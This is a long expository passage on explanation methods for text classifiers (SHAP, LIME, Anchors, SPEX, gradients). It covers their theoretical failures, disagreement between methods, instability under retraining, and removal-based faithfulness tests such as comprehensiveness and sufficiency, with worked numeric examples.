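The program tries one subset in 500 for the loan application and about one in 500,000 for the short review. The smaller fraction need not make the estimates less accurate, just as an opinion poll of 2,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. The 2,108 outputs are plenty for estimating 30 numbers if the words act more or less independently, but otherwise the output for one subset is a poor guide to the others. Finding out how much repeated runs disagree in practice requires experiments.

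The formula also doesn't specify how to calculate v(S) when the classifier needs a value for every feature, including those missing from S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common approaches. The program can replace the missing features with fixed reference values, such as a masking token for each missing word. It can also average over values drawn from other examples, or only over values that are likely given the features still present. The two averages give the same Shapley values when features are independent, but the words in a sentence never are. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution method makes assumptions, and they want researchers to report them along with the scores.

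### Why decision trees escape the cost

Many classifiers for tables are collections of decision trees, for which the number of subsets hardly matters. Suppose a collection has 100 trees, each with at most four yes-or-no tests on any path. Each tree has at most 16 end points, and the path to each depends on at most four columns, so only the 16 subsets of those columns matter there. This gives at most 256 cases per tree and 25,600 for the whole collection, compared with more than a million subsets of the 20 columns. The program can handle the trees separately because the Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree.

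TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for trees, is more efficient still and computes exact values without sampling. Its running time depends on the size of the trees, not the number of columns, so it works equally well on a bag of words with 41,356 columns. It can even score an absent word there, because a tree that splits on whether a post contains "god" sends posts without the word down a separate branch. Computing explanations for tables is therefore fast because of the kind of classifier people use on them. A transformer doesn't reach its answer through a short series of tests, and every token can affect every other.

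### Interactions in long texts

Giving each word a single score also loses information when words interact. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 70% chance of being positive, "bad" alone 10%, "not" alone 30%, and an empty text 50%. The Shapley formula gives "not" +20 points and "bad" zero, even though deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the output from 70% to 30%. "Bad" scores zero because adding it to the empty text lowers the output by 40 points, adding it to "not" raises the output by 40, and the formula averages the two effects.

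*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails". SPEX instead scores the pair. Scoring combinations takes a lot of computation because 1,000 words form about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods that scored combinations could handle only about 20 features.

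SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that each involves only a few words, usually fewer than five. It chooses which words to mask with an error-correcting code, a method for reconstructing a message from a noisy signal. Each strong combination then changes the outputs in a pattern that identifies its words, and SPEX decodes the pattern without trying every combination. This lets it handle inputs of about 1,000 features. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when many combinations each matter a little.

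It still takes roughly 20,000 runs of the classifier to explain an input of 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this to about a tenth by using another regularity. When three words form a strong combination, the pairs among them usually do too. Decision trees pick up such patterns easily because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore masks random sets of words, trains a collection of small trees to predict the classifier's outputs, and extracts the combinations from the trees. This last step is fast for the same reason that TreeSHAP is.

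In 2025, Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, using a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small transformer from 2019. They also tested it on three other datasets, including one of captioned images. They randomly masked parts of each input to make many copies, then measured how much of the variation in the model's output each explanation could reproduce. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than the best single-word scores. It also kept improving as the number of copies grew, while the single-word scores stopped improving, which suggests that the variation they missed was due to interactions. This is good evidence about masked copies, but most of those are out-of-distribution inputs.

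The gain is also hard to convey to readers. About 200 combinations were enough to reproduce the film-review outputs as well as the full set did, but that is too many to read. The strongest few can still be informative. For example, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX identified a combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which fits the suspicion that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle.

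*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (November 2026) objects that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets. It also questions a test in which Kang and colleagues compared SPEX's combinations of passages with the passages that people marked as necessary for answering a question. People listed the passages without grouping them, so agreement with their list does not show that SPEX combined the passages correctly.

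### What Anchors leaves out

An anchor uses no scores, and it can include "not" and "bad" as a pair. Lopardo and colleagues analysed how the method chooses these words. To test a candidate anchor, the program makes copies of the text that keep the anchor's words and replace each remaining word with the token "UNK" with a probability of one half. It looks for the shortest anchor that preserves the label in at least 95% of the copies. The proofs assume that the classifier works on TF-IDF weights and that the program checks every possible anchor, though in practice it uses a faster, approximate search.

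Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is correctly "very" and "good". If "very" occurs five times in a longer review, the program replaces each occurrence separately with probability one half, so the chance that all five disappear is one in 32. An anchor consisting of "good" alone then preserves the label in 97% of the copies, which meets the threshold, and the program selects it because it is shorter. With four occurrences the figure is 94%, just below the threshold, so "very" stays in the anchor. Lopardo and colleagues ran the standard program 100 times on each case, and "very" mostly disappeared from the anchor at the fifth occurrence.

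Therefore, the more often a reviewer uses a required word, the less likely Anchors is to include it in the explanation. LIME does not have this problem, because it deletes all occurrences of a word together. For the same classifier and review, it would give "very" and "good" a weight of about 0.5 each.

The two methods also rank words differently when the classifier is linear. Lopardo and colleagues proved that Anchors picks only words that favour the label, in descending order of their coefficient times the rarity part of TF-IDF, until the anchor reaches the required 95%. The number of times a word occurs does not affect this order, whereas LIME's score is proportional to that number. Suppose "tasty" occurs four times and adds 1 point each time, while "superb" occurs once and adds 2. LIME puts "tasty" first, with about twice the score of "superb", and Anchors picks "superb" first. Both rankings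 are reasonable descriptions of the classifier.

The linear result depends on an approximation with a loose error bound. The bound is at least 7.15/√d, which is 1.3 for a document with 30 distinct words. Because the approximated quantity is a probability, the error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this length. As with LIME, the formula is more accurate in practice than the proof guarantees, and Lopardo and colleagues found a close fit even for short documents.

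In 2023 they also checked the predicted order by running the standard program on restaurant, Yelp and film reviews. They divided the number of words that the actual and predicted anchors shared by the number of words in either. The average was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for films. For reviews on which the classifier was less than 75% confident, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 respectively. When a classifier is very confident, many different short anchors preserve its label, and the program returns one of them more or less at random. An applicant whose letter was refused with very high confidence could therefore get a different anchor that passes the test each time she asked.

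Lopardo and colleagues had no proof for neural networks, but they guessed that the gradient would take the place of the coefficient. Networks of three, ten and 20 layers, also taking TF-IDF weights as input, gave averages between 0.45 and 0.76 over all reviews. That is about as good as the linear results, but these networks still ignore word order.

### Gradients in directions without data

Computing gradients doesn't require deleting words, but high-dimensional input causes a different problem. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together in a collection of posts. A linear classifier starts training with random coefficients, say 0.9 for "Hong" and −0.5 for "Kong". Because the two words have identical feature columns, every training step changes both coefficients by the same amount. After a total rise of 0.3, they end at 1.2 and −0.2. In another training run, the coefficients go from −0.4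 and 0.8 to −0.1 and 1.1. Both classifiers add 1 point for "Hong Kong" and agree on every post in the collection. But the gradient of a linear classifier is its list of coefficients, so "Hong" looks like the important word in the first classifier and "Kong" in the second.

The posts determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Their difference comes from the random initialization, because no post contained one word without the other. Deleting single words does not remove this random difference, so LIME and deletion-based Shapley values would also return 1.2 and −0.2 on the first classifier. A Shapley value that averages only over likely texts would split the credit equally, because "Hong" already implies "Kong".

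Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, proved a more general version of this for two-layer neural networks. They assume that the data varies in only some directions of the input space. Training barely changes the gradient in the remaining directions, so that part of the gradient stays close to its random starting value. If two networks start from different random values, these parts of their gradients have almost nothing in common. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is at most of the order of 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of directions in which the data doesn't vary.

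With text, ℓ can be very large. Melamed and Caruana represented each IMDb film review by 500 words with 64 numbers each, or 32,000 dimensions in total. About 6,000 directions contained practically all the variation between reviews. If ℓ is the other 26,000, the cosine similarity would be around 0.006, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant. Some of those 26,000 directions are empty only because the program pads short reviews to 500 words. A loan table with 20 columns has at most a few empty directions.

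The leftover part of the gradient can also be large. Melamed and others had already shown that it does not shrink as the number of input dimensions grows, whereas the useful part should typically fall in proportion to 1/√d, where d is now the number of input dimensions. In a long text, the words with the largest gradients may therefore be the ones where the random leftover part happens to be largest.

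To filter it out, Melamed and Caruana train several more networks on the same data. They discard the words with unusually large gradients and keep those whose gradients point in similar directions in all the networks. On a hostile review of a Steven Seagal film, the largest gradients belonged mostly to neutral words, while the new method picked phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". On a malicious computer script it picked the commands that download and run hidden code.

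These are the only two examples, and they show that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful. The filter may even remove something true. In the "Hong Kong" case, the first classifier would react strongly to "Hong" on its own, and someone trying to deceive a spam filter or a malware detector would want to know that. Retraining shows what all the networks learned from the data, not what one particular network responds to. For an applicant whose letter resembles the training data, what the networks have in common is probably more useful. However, the Court of Justice reads the GDPR as requiring an explanation of the principles "actually applied" to her data, which are those of the particular classifier used to refuse her.

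### From simple classifiers to transformers

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) write in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that it is difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that an explanation method behaves as expected on a cutting-edge model. They propose at least making sure that it works on simple ones. This is a sensible minimum, and the failures it uncovers also occur on more complex models. LIME cannot cite a word that is absent from the document, whatever the classifier. Anchors will omit a word that the document repeats many times if the classifier needs only one occurrence to make its prediction for that document.

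The successes carry over only in part. Mardaoui and Garreau's proof that LIME's scores approach fixed values assumes little more than that the classifier's outputs are bounded, so it should extend to the probabilities that a transformer returns. But it does not show that those values are right. For a linear classifier, one can check them against the coefficients, but a transformer has no coefficient for "drive", because the word's effect depends on the rest of the text, including its order.

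The theory on gradients has a similar gap. Melamed and Caruana's theorem covers two-layer networks, but the film-review classifier in their experiment was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. They suggest future research on how gradients behave in the networks people actually use for text.

Some theory deals with transformers directly. Butler and colleagues cite proofs that transformers tend to rely on few interactions, each among few inputs, which SPEX requires. The general tendency does not guarantee that this holds for a particular classifier and letter. For the further regularity that ProxySPEX exploits, Butler and colleagues relied on measurements of 20 examples from each of two tasks. A method that passes every test on linear classifiers may still fail on a transformer, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

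## Experiments that compare explanations of the same prediction

The simplest experiment on a complex classifier, such as a transformer, is to explain one prediction with several methods and compare the results. It does not require knowing the right explanation in advance. If one method gives "hospital" as the main reason for refusing a loan and another gives "promise", at least one of them seems to be wrong.

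### Six methods on tables, news and images

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had seen the results conflict. The interviewees mostly looked at the top five to ten features, and 24 thought the scores of different methods were not directly comparable, so Krishna and colleagues compared rankings.

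Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the features that also have the same position in both lists. Suppose one method's top three words for the loan letter are "hospital", "rent" and "promise", and another's are "rent", "hospital" and "spring". Feature agreement is 0.67, because they share two of three words, but rank agreement is zero.

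Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of the input with a little random noise added. The tabular datasets were German Credit and COMPAS, which has seven columns on each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For text, an LSTM sorted AG News articles into four topics, and the researchers compared the top 11 words from each explanation, a quarter of the average text's length.

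For these 2022 news explanations, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher, reaching 0.61 between the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the methods disagreed more on text than on tables, and suggested that disagreement may worsen with more features.

The experiment cannot confirm this, partly because the measures depend on the number of features. If two methods ranked n features at random, their expected feature agreement would be k/n and their expected rank agreement would be 1/n.

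| Data | Features | Top features compared | Feature agreement by chance | Rank agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| German Credit | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| AG News | about 44 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

COMPAS has only seven columns, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. That is nearly the figure Krishna and colleagues singled out as good agreement on text. A rank agreement of 0.1 would be worse than chance on COMPAS but several times better than chance on news.

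Rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is a fairer measure because its average is zero for random rankings of any length. On text, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. But even on tabular data with only seven columns, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants.

The type of classifier also changed, since the experiments on tables did not include an LSTM. On the tables, the methods disagreed at least about as much on a neural network as on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Comparing the two tables with each other is cleaner because the types of classifier and the proportions of top features were the same. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, which fits the suggestion, but chance alone would also make it lower.

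The number of units an explanation ranks may affect agreement between methods more than the size of the raw input does. The best evidence for this comes from images. When Krishna and colleagues grouped pixels into segments that outline objects, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. On single pixels, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. However, the two results compare different pairs of methods, and a whole object may be easier to score than a pixel.

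Explanation methods still disagree when applied to newer classifiers. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, applied five methods to a transformer with about 400 million parameters. They compared each method's top 20 tokens using the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. The average was 0.27, so two lists typically shared eight or nine tokens, compared with about two for random lists from an abstract of average length. The overlap between LIME and SHAP was only slightly higher, at 0.31.

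Agreement was lowest, at 0.17, for an abstract in the category of general conditions, and highest, at 0.33, for one about a tumour. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues attribute the difference to the vagueness of the general conditions category. That is plausible, but they compared the methods on only one abstract per category, so the particular texts could also explain it.

Agreement can look better for the single most important word. *PLEX* (2025) introduces a method that explains a text without making altered copies of it. In a test on emotion detection, the method's top word matched LIME's nearly 80% of the time. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose as the lists grew longer. Some of that rise is automatic, because two lists that each contain nearly every word in a sentence must overlap.

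### Retraining the same classifier

Another kind of experiment keeps the explanation method fixed and changes the classifier. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), Zafar, Donini and colleagues trained pairs of transformers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top of the same pretrained language model. The two classifiers in each pair gave nearly all test texts the same labels. The experiment covered four transformers and four collections of text, including film reviews, financial headlines and biographies.

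For each text, they compared the top quarter of tokens in the two explanations, again using the Jaccard index but on a scale from 0 to 100. Random lists would score about 14. The averages were 68 for the plain gradient, 67 for SmoothGrad, 56 for integrated gradients and 65 for KernelSHAP. A score of 65 means the two lists shared about 79% of their tokens, so roughly one in five top tokens depended on how training happened to start.

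Zafar, Donini and colleagues count this as a failure because they expect equivalent classifiers to have the same explanation. But classifiers that give the same labels can still work differently, like the two in the "Hong Kong" example, in which case their explanations should differ. Zafar, Donini and colleagues themselves suggest redundancy as a cause. A favourable review often praises the film in several places, and each classifier may rely more on a different one.

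More recent work supports the idea that redundancy matters. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 transformers for each task, changing only the random seed. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the tokens. This method uses no random sampling, so any variation between explanations came from the classifiers.

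Loncour and colleagues' simplest task used ten-word sentences that each contained either "John" or "James", which decided the label. The explanations were almost identical across classifiers. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one classifier's explanation and the mean of the others fell to around 0.7. The method could not score the missing name, so it spread the scores over irrelevant words.

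Explanations were more stable for abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics than for French press articles classed as information or opinion. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the distinctive vocabulary of the two sciences explains the difference, but the press articles were also longer and in another language.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that the problem has no complete solution for rankings of features over a whole dataset when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose two classifiers are equally good, but one relies more on "Hong" and the other more on "Kong". Ranking the words in the same order for both classifiers would be wrong about at least one of them, so a faithful ranking has to change with the classifier. The only alternative is to call the two words tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

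This also happens outside text. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained classifiers and reporting ties where the order remains uncertain. As with Melamed and Caruana's retrained networks, the result describes the data better than it describes the one classifier a lender used.

Changing the type of classifier can also change the explanation. In an example from *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), two classifiers label the same defendant high-risk, but a collection of decision trees relies mainly on prior convictions and logistic regression relies mainly on age. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a faithful explanation can therefore be arbitrary. It may correctly describe the classifier in use, even though an equally accurate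 classifier would have led to a different explanation.

### Comparing with an untrained classifier

An explanation that reflects what a classifier learned should change when that learning is undone. In their second test in 2021, Zafar, Donini and colleagues compared each trained transformer with a copy whose top layers they reset to random values.

| Method | Overlap between two trained classifiers | Overlap between a trained and an untrained classifier |
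|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished the trained classifiers from the untrained ones. With the plain gradient, the explanation from an untrained classifier was as similar to the original as the explanation from a second trained classifier.

The experiment's design makes this result less surprising. The untrained copy kept the underlying language model and everything it had learned about words. For the gradient methods, Zafar, Donini and colleagues also used the size of each token's gradient but not its direction, so a word gets the same score whether it makes a review look favourable or hostile. These scores therefore measure only how sensitive the classifier is to each word, and the language model may determine much of that sensitivity.

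They also deleted tokens in order of importance until the label changed. Even on untrained classifiers, every method needed fewer deletions than a random order. KernelSHAP needed only about half as many as a random order on short film-review sentences with BERT, a 2018 transformer. An untrained classifier still computes its output from the words, so a correct explanation of it should beat a random order, although they treat this result as another failure. The result does show that beating a random order is not evidence that an explanation reveals anything the classifier learned in training.

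### Sentences instead of tokens

Grouping pixels improved agreement on images, and the obvious equivalent for text is to group words into sentences. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) repeated both tests with sentences as features, and also had people label highlighted texts. On IMDb film reviews with BERT and SHAP, the top quarter of sentences was identical for two trained classifiers in 53% of cases, while the top quarter of tokens was never identical. A trained and an untrained classifier shared no top sentences in 49% of cases, and no top tokens in 8%. Both results seem to favour sentences.

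But an average review has 232 words and only ten sentences, so the top quarter of its sentences is only two or three, depending on rounding. Lists that short are far more likely than longer ones to match completely or not at all by chance.

| Units | Top quarter | Identical by chance | Nothing in common by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sentences | 2 | 2.2% | 62% |
| 10 sentences | 3 | 0.8% | 29% |
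| 232 words | 58 | about 1 in 10^55 | about 3 in a billion |

The 49% for the untrained classifier is therefore about what random choices would produce. The 53% for trained classifiers is well above chance, but sentences need not be more stable than tokens to produce it. In the earlier test on IMDb, also with BERT and KernelSHAP, the two classifiers shared about 81% of their top tokens. If each of three top sentences also had an 81% chance of being shared, all three would match in 0.81³ = 53% of reviews. At the same rate, all 58 top words would match in about five reviews per million. The close fit is partly luck, since reviews vary in length and sentences in the same review are not independent, but equal reliability per sentence and per word is enough to produce both the sentence and word results.

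Wikipedia articles, which were classified for promotional writing, are a useful check because they average 117 sentences, so exact matches are very unlikely. For all four transformers, the median overlap between trained versions was 4 to 25 points lower for sentences than for tokens. The number of units explains why sentences lost their advantage, but not why they did worse than tokens. Perhaps many sentences share a promotional tone and get similar scores, so small changes in the classifier reorder them.

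SHAP's explanations varied less between runs when it scored sentences instead of tokens. Zafar and colleagues ran it ten times on the same text and classifier, and on film reviews the median overlap between runs was 62 to 67 points higher for sentences. Ten sentences have only 1,024 subsets, fewer than the 2,068 samples the program drew, so it had little left to estimate. On Wikipedia articles, where it could sample only a tiny fraction of the subsets, the gain was 12 to 36 points. The gain on film reviews disappeared when Zafar and colleagues scored tokens and added up the scores for each sentence, so the improvement came from having fewer features to sample, not from using sentences as such.

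These repeated runs also raise doubts about the earlier comparisons. A median gain of 62 points for BERT means that, for at least half the reviews, two runs on the same classifier had a token overlap of at most 38 out of 100. Yet the comparison of two different classifiers found an overlap of 68. That comparison probably used the same random deletions for both classifiers, or many more deletions. An applicant who requested an explanation twice might get new random deletions each time, which would make the two explanations less consistent.

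Scoring sentences is also less precise than scoring tokens. With BERT on film reviews, changing the label by deleting the top tokens required removing an average of 15% of the text, compared with 61% when deleting the top sentences. A sentence may contain one decisive word and twenty that have no effect, and a single score for the sentence cannot distinguish them.

### Why agreement does not establish faithfulness

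Two methods can agree and both miss the main reason for a prediction. For the loan letter, LIME and KernelSHAP would both rank "hospital" near the top, but neither could show that the absence of favourable words hurt the application far more.

Two methods can also disagree when both work correctly. In the earlier "not bad" example, "bad" had a Shapley value of zero although deleting it lowered the output by 40 points, because the two methods define a word's influence differently. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to such differences in definition, and argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct. Disagreement between two runs of the same method on the same classifier is a clearer sign of error, because the runs should produce the same result.

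Researchers can train a classifier so that different explanations of its predictions agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a training penalty for disagreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients. On a table of California housing data, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which the penalty did not cover, it rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell slightly. The penalty changed the classifier, possibly making it more like a linear one, but did not improve the explanation methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement alone does not make a classifier more interpretable.

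Some explanations are stable because they hardly depend on the prediction. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares how methods rank tokens when explaining the predicted label and when explaining a different one. For three methods, including one that scores each token by the attention a transformer gives it, the rank correlation was close to 1. These methods would rank the words in a review almost identically whether they were explaining a positive or a negative label. *XU-RS* (2026) sets strict thresholds for repeated explanations of a Llama language model's answers, including an average overlap of at least 75% in the top 20 tokens. It warns that these thresholds test only whether the explanations agree, not whether they identify meaningful evidence.

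A majority vote among methods may still help identify the worst of them. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, on random strings of words or punctuation marks with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so the highest-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear anywhere in the string. On strings of commas and full stops, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first positions in ModernBERT. In all six combinations of classifier and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest preference for certain positions.

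The same pattern appeared for both classifiers when they detected statements about causes in real text, though the biases were smaller. Kamp and colleagues tentatively suggest that an unusual explanation is more likely to be unreliable. But a classifier trained on random labels may really have become sensitive to the first token, in which case the plain gradient would be right even though most methods disagree with it.

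People have had little guidance on how to choose between conflicting explanations. In a 2022 survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. Half of them used their own rules, such as choosing a favourite method, and five had no way of deciding. Only two proposed measuring how accurately each explanation described the classifier.

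## Experiments that remove or replace words

Researchers usually measure how accurately an explanation describes a classifier by removing the words the explanation identifies as important and running the classifier again. If the output hardly changes, those words were probably not the reason for the label. LIME and sampled Shapley values also rely on removing words, so a poor removal method can both distort an explanation and keep the test from detecting the error.

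### What it means for a word to be absent

Suppose a transformer reads "The staff were not helpful" and gives it a 5% chance of being positive. To score "not", a method has to compare that output with the output for the same sentence without "not", and there are several ways to remove the word. Deleting it gives "The staff were helpful", a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with a mask token marks a hidden word, which could be "not" but could equally be "very". Zeroing its embedding replaces the numbers that represent the word with zeros, which don't correspond to any word.

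To make a fluent replacement, the method uses a language model to generate words that fit the gap, then averages the classifier's outputs over them, weighted by their probabilities. If the language model assigns probabilities of 50% to "very", 20% to "always" and 30% to "never", and the classifier gives the three sentences 98%, 95% and 4%, the average is 69%. With invented but plausible outputs for the other candidates, the score for "not" ranges from 25 to 91 points.

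| What replaces "not" | Chance of being positive | Score for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 96% | 91 points |
| A mask token | 60% | 55 points |
| A zeroed embedding | 30% | 25 points |
| Words that fit, averaged | 69% | 64 points |

These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. Deletion shows how the classifier's output would have changed if the writer had left out "not", while the average over replacements shows how much the choice of "not" mattered compared with other words that fit. The score from the zeroed embedding is the hardest to interpret, because no writer could have produced that input. Deletion works less well for the next word, "helpful", because removing it leaves the incomplete sentence "The staff were not".

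Deletion also shifts the position of every later token and may require tokenizing the text again. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by leaving the text unchanged and blocking the other tokens from drawing information from the "removed" one.

Removing a value from a table causes the same problem. A loan classifier usually needs a number in the duration column, so removing the 48 months means replacing them with another number, typically the average of about 20. A different replacement would give a different score. An applicant who wants a 20-month loan could at least exist, but the average of the codes for loan purpose means nothing, and an average duration combined with a very large loan amount may describe a loan that nobody would take out.

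Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured the resulting distortion in both kinds of data. They removed parts of the inputs at random and calculated how far the mix of predicted labels shifted. For text, they replaced words in medical exam questions with a placeholder and used a Llama language model. For three medical tables, they filled columns with averages and used a collection of decision trees. Even after retraining the models on such inputs, they found a shift of 0.15 to 0.17 for text and about 0.006 for the tables. On this scale (with natural logarithms), a rise in a two-label classifier's share of positive labels from 50% to 78% would be a shift of about 0.17. The models and tasks also differed, so text may not account for the whole gap. The decision trees could accept blank cells, but leaving cells blank instead of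 filling them made the shift larger on two of the three tables.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common removal measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label for the full text x, and let R be the words that the explanation names. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

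sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it names lowers the classifier's confidence, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words leaves that confidence high. Kamp and colleagues swap the two names, so anyone comparing published figures has to check the definitions.

The classifier above gives "The staff were not helpful" a 95% chance of being negative. Suppose one explanation names only "not", another names "not" and "helpful", and the test deletes words.

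| Named words | Chance of being negative without them | Comprehensiveness | Chance of being negative for them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 4% | 0.91 | 70% | 0.25 |
| not, helpful | 50% | 0.45 | 93% | 0.02 |

The one-word explanation scores far better on comprehensiveness, and the two-word explanation scores far better on sufficiency. Deleting "not" alone lowers the classifier's confidence more than deleting both words, even though it removes less evidence, because it leaves a sentence that is evidence for the positive label. If "not" were replaced with a mask token instead, the comprehensiveness of "not" would be only 0.55.

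Longer explanations tend to score better on sufficiency, so researchers normally compare explanations that name the same share of the words. Some newer tests instead keep each word with a probability that depends on its score, which uses the whole explanation rather than just the top few words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that these tests can again keep more words for one method than for another. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's average 0.4, a 50-word text keeps about 40 words for the first and 20 for the second. The difference in results may then come from the number of words kept rather than the quality of the scores.

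### Training classifiers on texts with gaps

A classifier trained on complete reviews has never seen one with 80% of its words masked, so a changed output may be due to the mangled text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this objection is too weak, because for a particular classifier, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the output to change.

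Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned from its data, but for inputs unlike any in that data, the output depends heavily on the random starting values and on settings the designers chose. They imagine a BERT classifier trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. Every explanation therefore compares the output for a word with the same more or less arbitrary output for the mask token. If that output is 90% positive, "good" looks unimportant and "awful" looks decisive, but another training run could make it 10% positive and reverse the result.

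In 2021, researchers tested how much different ways of removing tokens reduce a classifier's accuracy. They trained ten versions each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or blocked attention to them. On film-review sentences, setting the embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than using mask tokens did. Averaging over fluent replacements regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

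That last result is surprising, because fluent replacements should look the most like real text. But the low accuracy may not show that the replacements were strange to the classifier, as Hase and colleagues assume when they use accuracy as a sign of familiarity. Replacing "not" with "very" can lower accuracy by changing a text's meaning, even if the new text is just as familiar.

They solved this by including damaged texts in training. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy that kept the original label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on undamaged texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice between mask tokens, deletion and the other methods then made almost no difference.

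Deletion seems risky for this kind of training, though, at least on short texts. Because the copies keep their labels, the classifier could learn that "staff helpful" is a negative review. A mask token at least shows that something is missing. Retraining also produces a new classifier, which doesn't help an applicant whom the old one has already refused.

Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found a correction that takes less computation than retraining and leaves the classifier unchanged. They pass the classifier's outputs through a small linear formula, fitted so that the labels for damaged inputs match the labels for complete ones. With two labels, the formula has six adjustable numbers. It often removed the shift in labels as well as retraining did, or better, without reducing accuracy. However, their evidence that it improves LIME and SHAP explanations comes from brain scans. The formula also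 takes no account of which word is missing, so it can correct a general drift towards one label but not the particular effect of losing "not".

### Searching for the best-scoring words

Hase and colleagues also tried looking directly for the set of words with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency, without scoring individual words first. Their parallel local search starts from ten random sets. It repeatedly tries a slightly different set and keeps it if the measure improves. They compared it with LIME, integrated gradients, Anchors and a plain random search, which draws sets at random and returns the best one. Each method could run the classifier about 1,000 times per explanation. These are the 2021 results, in percentage points, for BERT on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages:

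| Method | Comprehensiveness, ordinary classifier | Comprehensiveness, trained on gaps | Sufficiency, trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 | −1.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Anchors | 29.9 | 15.5 | 6.1 |
| Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 | −2.5 |
| Parallel local search | 72.8 | 47.8 | −3.5 |

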